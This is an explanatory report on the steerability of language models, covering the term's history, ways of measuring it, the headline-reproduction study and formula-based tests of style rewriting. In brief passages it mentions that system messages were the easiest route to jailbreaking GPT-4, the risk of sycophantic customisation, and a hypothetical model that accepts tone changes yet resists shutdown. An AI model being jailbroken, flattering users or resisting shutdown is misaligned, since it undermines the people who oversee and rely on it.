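# Steerability of language models: what it means to control tone and intellectual style

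## What steerability means, and which elements of style it covers

Steerability is the degree to which people can get a language model to behave as they want. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. The behaviour can be almost anything, from the opinions in a model's answers to their length. Much of what matters to people who write or read with these systems is style, which includes how formal, warm or blunt an answer is, which words it uses, how it argues and how much doubt it expresses. Researchers have applied the word "steerability" to generative models since at least 2019, though their definitions differ somewhat. AI companies use it for both a product feature and a safety goal.

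The question of why some leaves turn red in autumn can be answered in different styles. A warm answer for a beginner might be, "What a nice thing to wonder about! Leaves are green because of a chemical that catches sunlight. In autumn the tree takes that chemical apart to save the useful bits, and some trees make a red colouring at the same time, like the one in red cabbage." An expert's note might be, "Chlorophyll degradation plus new anthocyanin synthesis, favoured by bright days and cool nights." A sceptic might write, "The usual story is that the colour was there all along and the green hid it. That explains yellow leaves but not red ones, because most of the red pigment is new. Scientists still dispute why a tree would use sugar on a leaf it is about to drop. The favourite explanation is that the pigment acts as a sunscreen, and another is that it warns off insects."

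The botany is the same in all three. The first two differ mainly in vocabulary, length and friendliness. The third differs less obviously, in that it picks out a common belief, tests it against a case, ranks the remaining explanations and leaves the matter open. A model is steerable in manner if a user can get any of the three from it on request, with the botany still correct.

### Where a model's default manner comes from

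A language model has a default style even when nobody asks for one. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the two stages of training behind ChatGPT. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a great deal of Internet text, and so picks up grammar, facts and a vast range of writing styles. In the second stage, which researchers call post-training, the company trains the model on a narrower set of examples that human reviewers help to produce and rate under written guidelines. Much of the familiar assistant's voice comes from this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of its next model, also attributes steering to post-training. Without it, a user needs a carefully written prompt just to get the model to answer a question.

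A model's baseline is how it behaves when nobody has tried to steer it. Any measure of steering has to account for this baseline, because a model may already be doing what the user wants. For example, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that models tend to summarise academic papers in a formal, academic tone even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The researchers removed such cases from their data because an apparent success would not have been evidence that the steering worked.

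Users change a model's default style mostly by asking. Developers who build products on a model can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and applies throughout it. A bank might use one to keep its assistant brief and formal with every customer.

### A short history of the word

The term comes partly from image processing. In 1991 William Freeman and Edward Adelson described "steerable filters", image filters that can be set to any orientation by combining a few fixed ones. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, borrowed the adjective for a family of programs that generate pictures. They looked for directions in a model's internal space that would zoom, shift or recolour a picture, then tested how far they could move along each direction before it stopped working. They could turn a red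 sports car blue, but a fire engine stayed red. They attributed this to the training data, in which sports cars come in many colours and fire engines are almost always red. More generally, they found that how far they could change an attribute was roughly proportional to how much it varied in the training pictures. The same may be true of prose, but experiments on images can't establish that.

Language researchers may well have adopted the metaphor independently, though they first used the word "control". In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at the software company Salesforce trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a label, called a control code, in front of each passage to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, while CTRL learns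 p(x|c), the probability of x given a code c. A user who types a code before a prompt therefore gets the kind of text that followed that code in training. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a passage with a scream and a spider under the horror code. Under the reviews code, it wrote a review with a rating of 4.0 by a satisfied customer whose husband uses the knives to cut up his own meat.

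The developers of such a model have to choose its codes before they train it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, got round this a few months later with a method known as PPLM. They left the language model as it was and attached a much smaller second model, whose only job is to estimate p(a|x), the probability that a text x has some attribute a, such as positive sentiment. The two combine by Bayes' rule:

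p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) · p(x)

Dathathri and colleagues described steering a language model so that its output has a chosen attribute and is still plausible as language. Before selecting each piece of text, their method works out which small change to the network's internal state would raise the attribute's score, and makes that change. It also pulls the model back towards its unmodified predictions to keep the sentences fluent. The attribute model, which provides the score, can be as simple as a list of words about a topic. A strength setting controls how hard the method pushes, and at zero the model is unchanged. They called the settings "control knobs".

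Both systems changed the content of a text along with its style. Given the opening "Anarchism is", CTRL produced an encyclopedia-style definition under the Wikipedia code, but under the code for books it produced a case for anarchism as "the only true and practical form of Socialism". PPLM continued "The potato" with a warning that it is a bad idea and can kill you when set to negative sentiment, and with a family recipe when set to positive. Dathathri and colleagues did distinguish their work from text style transfer, a neighbouring field that tries to separate style from content, but neither system would have been much help to a reader who wanted the same botanical facts in three different voices.

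Two years later, Anthropic (2021), then a new AI safety company, announced $124 million of funding to build "prototypes of reliable and steerable AI systems". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company's aim in much the same terms, adding "interpretable". Anthropic used "steerable" in a broad sense. When it announced a later funding round, it listed its techniques for making language models "helpful and harmless" under steerability and robustness. This sense is closer to a developer's ability to make a model behave well than to a customer's ability to choose its tone.

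OpenAI gave "steerability" its everyday product meaning. In February 2023 it said that it was developing an upgrade to let users customise ChatGPT within bounds set by society. It also warned that extreme customisation could produce sycophantic systems that amplify what people already believe. In March, in a section of the GPT-4 announcement headed "Steerability", OpenAI said that developers could describe the model's style and task in a system message, whereas the existing ChatGPT personality had "fixed verbosity, tone, and style". In one demonstration, reported by The Hill, GPT-4 was instructed to be a "socratic tutor". When a user asked how to solve a linear equation, it began by proposing to analyse the equations and asked the user a question. So the first well-known example of steerability in a chat product involved a way of teaching, which goes well beyond a friendlier or drier voice.

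The same section of the announcement includes the admission that system messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, that is, to get it past its safety limits. People with bad intentions can use the same channel that developers use to reshape a model's behaviour.

### Steering is an act, steerability a degree

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defines steering as "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior", and its software toolkit sorts steering methods by where they intervene. A person can change what goes into the model (the prompt), the model itself (by further training, for instance), its internal state while it runs, or the procedure that selects its output. A system message belongs to the first group. PPLM belongs to the third, as do steering vectors, which have largely replaced it. A steering vector is a direction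 in a model's internal activations that strengthens some attribute when added to them.

Steerability is how far such efforts succeed. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group at IBM, describes it as the extent to which somebody can steer a model along a given dimension, and says that some models are easier to steer than others. Steerability is therefore a property of a model, a means of control and a target taken together, so a model that responds well to training may respond badly to a prompt.

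The 2024 paper also observes that much of the field uses "steering" and "aligning" interchangeably. This is understandable, since both words describe moving a model's behaviour towards a target, and researchers use the same tools for both: prompts, fine-tuning and changes to activations. But "aligned" usually means that a model behaves as it ought to by the standard of somebody's values or intentions, while "steerable" means only that someone can direct its behaviour. Miehling and colleagues focused on steerability because they doubted that a single target was the right one. Many training pipelines aim at something like an average of human preferences, whereas a steerable model could take on different outlooks for different groups. A model with one admirable manner that users couldn't change would be aligned, by some standards, but hardly steerable. Few people would call a model aligned if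 any user could push it into cruelty, even though it would be very steerable.

Once steerability is a degree, somebody has to choose the scale, and here the literature divides. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a slope, following a definition from 2024. The experimenter applies a steering vector at a range of strengths λ, records the average tendency m(λ) towards the target behaviour at each, and fits a straight line:

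m(λ) ≈ b + sλ

The slope s is the steerability. The intercept b is roughly the baseline, so behaviour the model already shows doesn't count towards its steerability. The measure doesn't account for the rest of the text, so the slope can be high even when the answers are becoming incoherent. Fan and colleagues sort each attempt into three outcomes: the attribute fails to appear, it appears in a coherent answer, or the answer is incoherent. As they increased the steering strength, the share of successes first rose and then fell.

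In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between the text a user asked for and the text the model produced, across several attributes at once. Tests of instruction following, by contrast, commonly score only whether the model did what it was asked. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability, which is what a model can produce, from steerability, which is what a person can get it to produce.

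*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability more broadly. Its definition includes instruction following as the most basic form, along with role-play, adaptation to a user's preferences, and fidelity to a community's values and communication styles. The researchers built their test from 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. They gave 13 models sample answers typical of one forum, then asked multiple-choice questions about what that forum would say. The best models scored about 65%, compared with 81% for human experts. Although the definition includes communication styles, the multiple-choice questions test only whether a model can identify a community's opinions, not whether it can write like its members.

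Steerability is also distinct from corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates this as remaining amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. A model could change its tone on request and still resist being shut down, or accept every correction from its developers while being unable to vary its voice.

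### Tone, register, style and persona

Papers on steering use these four words loosely, and sometimes as synonyms. Keeping them apart makes the experiments easier to compare.

Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or subject, such as warmth, dryness, impatience or enthusiasm. Register is a term from linguistics for the variety of language that suits a situation. A surgeon describes the same operation in different registers to a colleague, a patient and a child. Tone and register vary independently. For example, a solicitor's letter of condolence can be formal in register and kind in tone.

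Style is the broadest of the four. It covers all of a writer's choices about how to put something, including tone, register, sentence length, layout, favourite words and the use of examples. A useful but imperfect test of whether a feature belongs to style, discussed further below, is whether two texts could differ in it and still give the reader the same information.

A persona is a consistent set of traits, attitudes and ways of speaking that a model takes on, like a patient tutor or a ship's captain. It usually includes a tone and a register, and it can also include convictions. The persona dimensions in the dataset that Miehling and colleagues used in 2024 include agreeableness, which seems to be a matter of manner, but also political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. Someone who asks a model for a persona may therefore be asking for opinions as well as a voice,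 perhaps unintentionally.

### What can be controlled, and who can tell

Researchers and companies have treated many features as things a user might set. In practice, these features differ in how people can check whether the setting worked. For some, a short program can count something in the text. Others require a judge to read it, either a person or, far more cheaply, another language model with a scoring guide.

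| Element | Everyday example | Rule or judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | "Dear Dr Osei" in place of "hi Ama" | Rule, from the mix of parts of speech |
| Reading difficulty | A tax rule that a twelve-year-old can follow | Rule, from sentence length and syllables per word |
| Length | A reply that fits in a text message | Rule: a word count |
| Vocabulary | A hotel description that stops repeating "stunning" | Rule for variety; judge for whether the words fit |
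| Emotion | A eulogy that sounds sad | Judge |
| Warmth | A rejection letter that leaves the applicant some dignity | Judge |
| Enthusiasm | "Hooray, you passed!" in place of "You passed." | Judge, or a rule for one marker such as "hooray" |
| Humour | A wedding speech with jokes that suit the grandparents | Judge |
| Formatting | A recipe in numbered steps, without emojis | Rule |
| Persona | A museum guide in the voice of a Victorian botanist | Judge |
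| Expressed certainty | "Probably a virus" in place of "It's a virus" | Rule for hedging words; judge for how sure the whole sounds |
| Form of argument | Essay feedback that asks questions before it corrects | Judge |

Chang and colleagues chose formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length for their experiments because each can be scored with a formula that anyone can inspect and that always gives the same text the same score. If a model judged the text instead, an apparent failure to steer might be the judge's mistake. They present the four attributes as an illustration of the method and don't claim that these attributes matter most. However, a formula measures only a proxy for the attribute. For example, a reading-grade score based on syllables and sentence length will rate a page of short, cryptic sentences about quantum theory as easy.

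A good judge can assess a stylistic feature directly, and there is some evidence that a language model can be a good judge. Fan and colleagues used a small language model to label 1.4 million pieces of steered text on 150 target features, and had three people annotate a sample of 600 to check its labels. Agreement with the people was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the model even for features a program could count, such as whether a response contains emojis. They give the example of a response made up only of emojis, which would pass the count but be useless as an answer.

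Readers are the natural judges of emotion in a text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, a human evaluation from 2026, collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. As the researchers increased the steering strength, raters perceived a stronger emotion in the text for five of the six emotions tested. Counting words could not have established this. The sixth emotion shows that a setting can change the text without readers perceiving the effect its designer intended.

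Whether a rule can check the style or a judge is needed also depends on how the user phrases the goal. The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers language features, sentiment and personality, and states each target at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the first level is simply high enthusiasm, the second specifies a strategy (celebratory emphasis), and the third requires the word "hooray". Each level is easier to verify than the one before but further from what most people want when they ask for enthusiasm, since a dull paragraph containing "hooray" meets the third target and misses the first. Xu and colleagues had a language model score all three levels from 0 to 4, with separate scores for fluency and for whether the answer still did what was asked.

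Features that are easy to count can still be hard to control, at least with one method. When Fan and colleagues steered three small models through their internal activations, they succeeded in roughly 7 to 15% of attempts for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, depending on the model and method, compared with 13 to 27% for personas, topics and other broad features.

### Intellectual style

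The last two rows of the table, certainty and form of argument, belong to a category with no settled technical name, though steering researchers have studied parts of it. The 150 features that Fan and colleagues tested include asking a clarifying question and giving an explicit warning, which they class as discourse-level behaviour, between formatting and persona. Xu and colleagues built a separate set of targets for "reasoning patterns", outside their three main domains. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presents a first draft of the rules for its models' behaviour, describes behaviour as including tone, personality and response length. Its list of defaults includes expressing uncertainty, asking clarifying questions when necessary and not trying to change anyone's mind. These habits of thinking appear alongside instructions about efficiency and tool use, without a heading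 of their own.

In this report, intellectual style means the manner of thinking that a text displays in how it argues, explains, gives examples, hedges and disagrees. The definition covers only what a reader can see on the page. A paragraph can weigh objections in good order whether or not the computation that produced it went through anything similar.

The earlier test, that two texts can differ in style and still convey the same information, is also harder to apply to intellectual style. "Red pigment protects the leaf from strong light" and "red pigment may protect the leaf from strong light" differ by one hedge. In the table, this is a change in expressed certainty, which is an element of style. But to a botanist the sentences are different claims, and the evidence might support only one of them. A user who asks for a more confident voice can therefore get a false statement, which is not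 a risk with requests for shorter sentences or fewer emojis.

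## Steerability and capability: asking people to reproduce a model's own headlines

Suppose an editor asks a model for a dry, ironic headline and gets a cheerful one. If the model can't write the headline the editor has in mind, it lacks the capability. If it can, but the editor hasn't found an instruction that produces it, the problem is steerability. A score for the finished headline doesn't distinguish these cases. Vafa and colleagues found a way to measure steerability separately and tried it on people rewriting news headlines.

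### Splitting the shortfall

Their framework starts from everything a model is able to output, which they call its producible set. Let X be all possible texts and S the texts that the model can produce. Let r(x) be how much a particular user values a text x, and let h be the text that this user ends up with after working with the model. Finally, let R(X) be the value of the best text in X, and R(S) the value of the best text in S. The user's shortfall is R(X) − r(h). Subtracting R(S) and adding it back splits the shortfall into two parts:

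R(X) − r(h) = [R(X) − R(S)] + [R(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which is what the user loses because the model can't write the ideal text. The second is the steerability gap, which is what the user loses by not getting the best text the model can write. Neither can be negative, because S is part of X and h is part of S.

Suppose the editor rates headlines from 0 to 10. The ideal headline would get a 10, the best one the model can produce would get an 8, and the one the editor actually gets is a 5. The shortfall of 5 consists of a producibility gap of 2 and a steerability gap of 3. The editor then switches to a newer model that can produce a 9, but gets only a 4 out of it. The producibility gap has shrunk to 1, but the steerability gap has grown to 5, so the editor ends up with a worse headline from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues point out that, in principle,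 a model could be able to produce everything people want and still give them very bad results.

Both gaps are hard to measure because nobody can observe the editor's preferences directly or search through every headline a model might write to find the best one. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by taking a text g that the model has already written and asking people to make the model write it again. The value of any text is now minus its distance from this goal, r(x) = −d(g, x), so the best possible value is 0, which g achieves. The model wrote g, so g is in both S and X. R(S) and R(X) are therefore both 0, and the producibility gap is zero. The remaining shortfall is d(g, h), the distance between the goal and what the user got, which other people can judge by comparing the two texts.

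### The headline study

The researchers created the goals by having each of five language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Participants saw the original headline and the rewrite, and had five attempts to instruct the same model to turn the original into the rewrite. To prevent them from dictating the answer, they couldn't use any word from the rewrite unless it was also in the original. 62 people worked on 118 goals, and another 70 people judged the results.

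Judges rated the headlines as if the goal were what they had wanted, and were "very satisfied" with only 17% of them. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, about halfway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". The models barely differed, with the share of "very satisfied" ratings ranging from 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Making more attempts didn't help much either. In 47% of cases, with a standard error of 3 points, judges found the last attempt closer to the goal than the first, which is no better than chance.

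One participant had to get the model to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article. The model's first answer, "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", was quite close but didn't mention the television series. The rules forbade the participant from using the word "Sopranos", so the participant asked the model to "highlight the high-pitched voice of the artist". The next headline began "High Notes of Heredity". The word "Sopranos" appeared on the fourth attempt, but by then the scholarly tone was gone. The fifth headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", included the son's full name but left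 out the series again.

### Whether people learn to steer

The same researchers ran a larger study with ten image models, in which 277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures. The judges rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory. Here the last of five attempts did beat the first, but only 62% of the time.

The best of the five attempts was a clearer improvement on the first, but that isn't good evidence of learning. If a person's five attempts differed only by chance, the best would still beat the first 80% of the time. To estimate how much of the improvement was due to chance, the researchers gave GPT-4o each person's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the goal or the picture the prompt had produced. The best picture from these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement when GPT-4o had as many attempts as the person, and 87% when it had 20.

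So about half of what looks like learning could come from trying several things and keeping the best. This may overstate the role of luck, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and extra detail may help whatever the picture is. They did this only for images, so there is no equivalent figure for headlines.

Other evidence suggests that people do adjust to a model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly assigned people to copy a picture with either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. The DALL-E 3 users made closer copies. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement, and the other half came from people writing different prompts for the better model. When the task was to design a logo, with no picture to copy,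 changes in prompting accounted for only about 7% of the gain.

These results are compatible. Participants in the copying experiment made at least ten attempts each and could triple their pay by finishing in the top fifth. Jahani and colleagues also averaged over ten images for every prompt, so one lucky image couldn't be mistaken for skill. People seem to learn something when they have a clear target, a good reason to try and enough attempts, though five attempts may be too few to show this reliably. But the targets in the copying experiment were stock images rather than the models' own output, so its scores reflect both the steerability gap and the producibility gap.

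### A model with one possible output

A program that answers every request with "Local Man Wins Prize" is perfectly steerable by the definition above. Its producible set has one member, so every user gets the best text in the set and the steerability gap is zero. Any dissatisfaction users have with the output counts as a problem of producibility. The program would also get a perfect score in the headline study, because the goal would always be that headline and every participant would reproduce it. It would score zero on the slope measure of steerability, because its behaviour never changes.

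Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version with the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which builds each picture from random noise determined by a number called a seed. They restricted the model to one, two or three seeds instead of the usual four billion or so. This made the model more steerable, because people found it easier to reproduce its pictures, but less useful, because it could no longer come as close to pictures that other models had made.

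Steerability alone therefore doesn't measure a model's quality. Ranking models by it is also risky, because each model is tested on goals taken from its own outputs. Users would have an easier task with a model whose rewritten headlines all sounded much the same than with one that wrote in a wide range of voices. But greater capability doesn't have to reduce steerability. DALL-E 3 can produce more sophisticated pictures than DALL-E 2, and people steered it no worse.

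### How much of the result comes from the test

The ban on goal words makes the headline task rather like the party game Taboo. A real editor who wanted "Sopranos" in a headline would type it, though a real editor seldom has the finished headline to look at. The ban might also explain some of the lack of progress, because once a participant has described the style, many of the remaining differences are particular words that the rules forbid. Participants in the image study had no forbidden words and still did badly, although a picture is harder to describe than a headline.

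The bigger problem for anyone interested mainly in tone is that the judges compared each result with one exact headline. The first Gandolfini attempt had roughly the right tone but different wording, and an editor who wanted only a mock-scholarly tone might have been happy with it. So 17% is probably too low an estimate of how often people can get the tone they want.

Random sampling also makes the task harder. A language model usually chooses each word at random, weighted by probability, so even the prompt that produced the goal headline might not produce it twice. Some of the distance between goal and result would therefore remain however well the participant wrote. Vafa and colleagues could have checked this by running the original prompt again and having people rate the results, but they didn't do so for headlines. For images, they let some participants choose the random seed, and scores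 didn't change significantly. But those participants didn't know the goal's seed, so this doesn't settle how much of the distance is due to chance.

Sampling also complicates the idea of a producible set, because a model that samples gives nearly every sequence of words at least a tiny probability. Read literally, S then contains almost everything, and a model that writes a good headline once in a billion attempts is as capable as one that writes it every time. Best-of-N sampling, drawing many answers and keeping the best, works because a model can produce things it rarely does. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, counts an output as reachable only if its probability is above a chosen threshold. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without one the line between capability and steerability depends on how many samples someone is willing to draw.

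The steerability gap also depends on the person doing the steering, and better prompters might well have exceeded 17%. People can probably improve at prompting. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an automated tutor on 15 professional software developers, and 13 of them wrote better prompts afterwards. Their initial scores were almost unrelated to their years of programming experience. The study was small and concerned prompts for code. The model that scored the prompts was also set up in the same way as the tutor's evaluator, so the developers may partly have learned what that evaluator scores highly. *RLPE* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that write prompts for other models. Several models revised the same prompts for reasoning problems, and the one that the researchers had trained for the job improved them most.

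But poor prompting can't be the whole explanation. In the image study, judges read each participant's first prompt and decided whether it better described the goal image or the image the model had made from it. They chose the goal image 54% of the time. In those cases, the participant had described the goal image at least roughly, and the model had made something else.

### Later tests, and the problem of finding the words

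The headline study used five language models from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones, so the 17% may not hold for current models. The way people write prompts has changed too. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that people had become less likely to spell out what they wanted the system to do. They seem to expect it to work out the rest. That is sensible if models have become better at guessing, but a guess is less likely to help someone who wants one particular headline.

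The Apple study removed human skill as a factor by having a script prompt the models. The script asked three small models for a story with a given formality, from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the score missed the target, the script told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and measured levels. Cheng and colleagues had checked that stories at both ends of the scale were possible. They called a model fully controllable if it could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the conversation openings they tried. None of the three met this standard within five turns, but two did when the first request included five examples. The models also tended to overshoot the target after feedback. The broad results were the same whether the models sampled their words or always picked the most likely one, so chance wasn't the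 main cause.

Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when asked once without examples, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. The test is a little unfair, since "formality 0.3" means very little to anyone who hasn't seen how the scoring program uses its scale. Examples helped two of the three models, which fits this explanation. Still, the results show that clear and patient feedback doesn't guarantee control, at least over small models.

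People who struggle to say what they want may do better if they can choose from options. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 people and an older version of Stable Diffusion. Some rewrote their prompts as before, while others wrote one prompt and then picked from variations that the system suggested. When the researchers had optimised the suggestions using simulated users, the average improvement was more than twice the improvement from rewriting. Both groups used the same image model, so the researchers had increased steerability without changing capability. This is the study's best evidence that the two are distinct.

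*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) does something similar for prose. It generates 30 versions of a text, identifies the main ways they differ, and gives the writer a slider for each, with labels such as "Formality" or "Vividness". Sixteen regular users of AI writing tools revised texts with both the sliders and ordinary prompts. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, liked a slider called "Dissonance" and explained, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

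The sliders took less effort, but participants thought they had succeeded about equally well with either method, giving themselves a median of 6 out of 7. The headline study's figure of 17% "very satisfied" is much less favorable, but it came from strangers comparing the result with a fixed target, whereas Mallavarapu and Gu's participants judged their own work and could stop whenever they liked it. Their high ratings could mean either that they steered the model well or that they came to like what it gave them.

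## Steerability and instruction following: rewriting a text along four measured dimensions

Chang and colleagues keep the goal fixed by setting it in numbers before the model writes anything. A program generates a request, such as making a text longer and more formal, and a model rewrites the text. Formulas then measure the result, so no person has to judge it. The test is therefore narrow, but it can cover thousands of requests and show how each rewrite missed its goal.

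### Four formulas

The first attribute is reading difficulty, for which the researchers use the Flesch-Kincaid grade. A team working for the US Navy derived this formula in 1975 to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words raise the grade, and nothing else affects it.

The second is formality, for which they use a score that Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele proposed in 1999. Informal language leans on its context. "She left it there" makes sense only to someone who already knows who left what, and where, while formal writing tends to name things. The score therefore adds up the kinds of word that do the naming and subtracts the kinds that depend on context or go with them:

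formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text, so the score runs from 0 to 100.

The sentence "We fixed the pump because it leaked" has 7 words and 8 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (8 ÷ 7) − 15.59, or about 0.6. One noun and one article make up 29% of the words, and two pronouns and two verbs make up 57%. The conjunction "because" belongs to neither group. The formality is (29 − 57 + 100) ÷ 2 = 36. The table compares this sentence with two rewrites.

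| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We fixed the pump because it leaked. | 7 | 8 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Repair of the pump followed the discovery of a leak. | 10 | 15 | 6.0 | 90 |
| We fixed the pump because it leaked, and then it leaked again, so we fixed it again. | 17 | 20 | 4.9 | 21 |

The first rewrite raises both scores. The second raises the grade because it is a long sentence, but lowers the formality because it is made mostly of pronouns, verbs and adverbs. So the two measures can move in opposite directions, even though formal prose is usually harder to read.

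The third attribute is variety of vocabulary. A program reads the text and tracks the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Repetition lowers this ratio, and whenever it drops below about 0.72, the program restarts the count. The score is the average number of words between restarts. The fourth attribute, length, is a word count. None of these numbers means much for a single sentence, and the researchers used only texts of at least 50 words.

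### Distance from the goal

Grades, percentages and word counts aren't directly comparable, so Chang and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. They scored 8,303 texts and, for each dimension, set 0 and 1 at the ends of the range covering the middle 95% of scores. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9, so a tenth of the scale is about one school year. For formality, the ends are 40.4 and 69.1. The four scores give each text a position in a four-dimensional space, which they call goal-space, and a request to rewrite a text is a request to move it to another position.

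Let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the goal and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

This number is the same for a model that went in the right direction but stopped short and for one that went the right distance and drifted sideways. The researchers therefore split the error into a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

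miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ length of the requested move

orthogonality = error at right angles to it ÷ length of the actual move

Orthogonality is their measure of side effects. The name is a little confusing, since a high score is bad. The best possible value for all three measures is 0.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but equally formal. The source text scores 0.3 on difficulty and 0.4 on formality, or (0.3, 0.4), and the goal is (0.6, 0.4), which means going from roughly a sixth-grade text to a ninth-grade one. The model returns a rewrite at (0.5, 0.6). It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.33. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in formality divided by the total distance the text moved.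 That distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested move and the actual one. In the example, that angle is 45 degrees.

A pass/fail check of the instruction "make it harder to read" would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and pass this rewrite. It would also pass a perfect rewrite at (0.6, 0.4) and one at (1.0, 1.0) that reads like a statute, although a user would immediately notice the difference.

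### The results

The source texts came from news articles, Reddit posts about embarrassing experiences, English fiction and summaries of television episodes. For the main test, the researchers chose 64 of them and gave each 32 different goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, by between 0.1 and 0.7, and left the fourth unchanged. They drew the goals at random so that unusual combinations would come up as often as familiar ones. A benchmark built from real conversations would include many requests to make a text longer and more formal, but hardly any to make one shorter and more formal.

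The prompts described the size of each requested change in ordinary words, using "slightly" for changes under 0.2, "much" for changes over 0.5, and no modifier in between. When scoring, the researchers sorted the requested and actual changes into these same bands, so a model didn't lose marks for failing to guess an exact number. The default prompt also told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward.

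Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a position in goal-space at random. If the whole error were in reading difficulty, 0.452 would be about four and a half school years. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the right size of change: median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But side effects hardly improved with size or age in any of the model families. The best median orthogonality in the Llama family was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B, which is about 46 degrees from the intended direction, assuming the text moved towards the goal and not away from it. A move in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91.

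Orthogonality in the main test includes more than unrequested changes. Suppose a user wants a text much more formal and slightly longer, and gets one that is slightly more formal and much longer. The user requested both changes, but the proportions are wrong, so the text has moved in the wrong direction and orthogonality is high. Since every request involves three attributes, some of the 0.718 must come from wrong proportions like these rather than from side effects.

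The results for difficulty and formality are clearer, although each of these requests also changed vocabulary, length or both. Chang and colleagues plotted how Llama-3.3-70B responded to requests to change difficulty but not formality, and the arrows formed a "current" from easy and informal to difficult and formal. The model's median steering error was also lower when a request called for the two attributes to move in the same direction (0.404) than in opposite directions (0.535). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern.

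### Better prompts, more attempts, more training

The researchers tested whether better prompts would help Llama-3.1-8B, including prompts that suggested specific edits, asked the model to plan its edits first, or stated the goal on a scale from 1 to 10. Suggesting specific edits and omitting the instruction to leave everything else unchanged cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high with every prompt. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) also found that numbers in a prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", gave worse-calibrated control than a method that adjusts the probabilities of words during generation.

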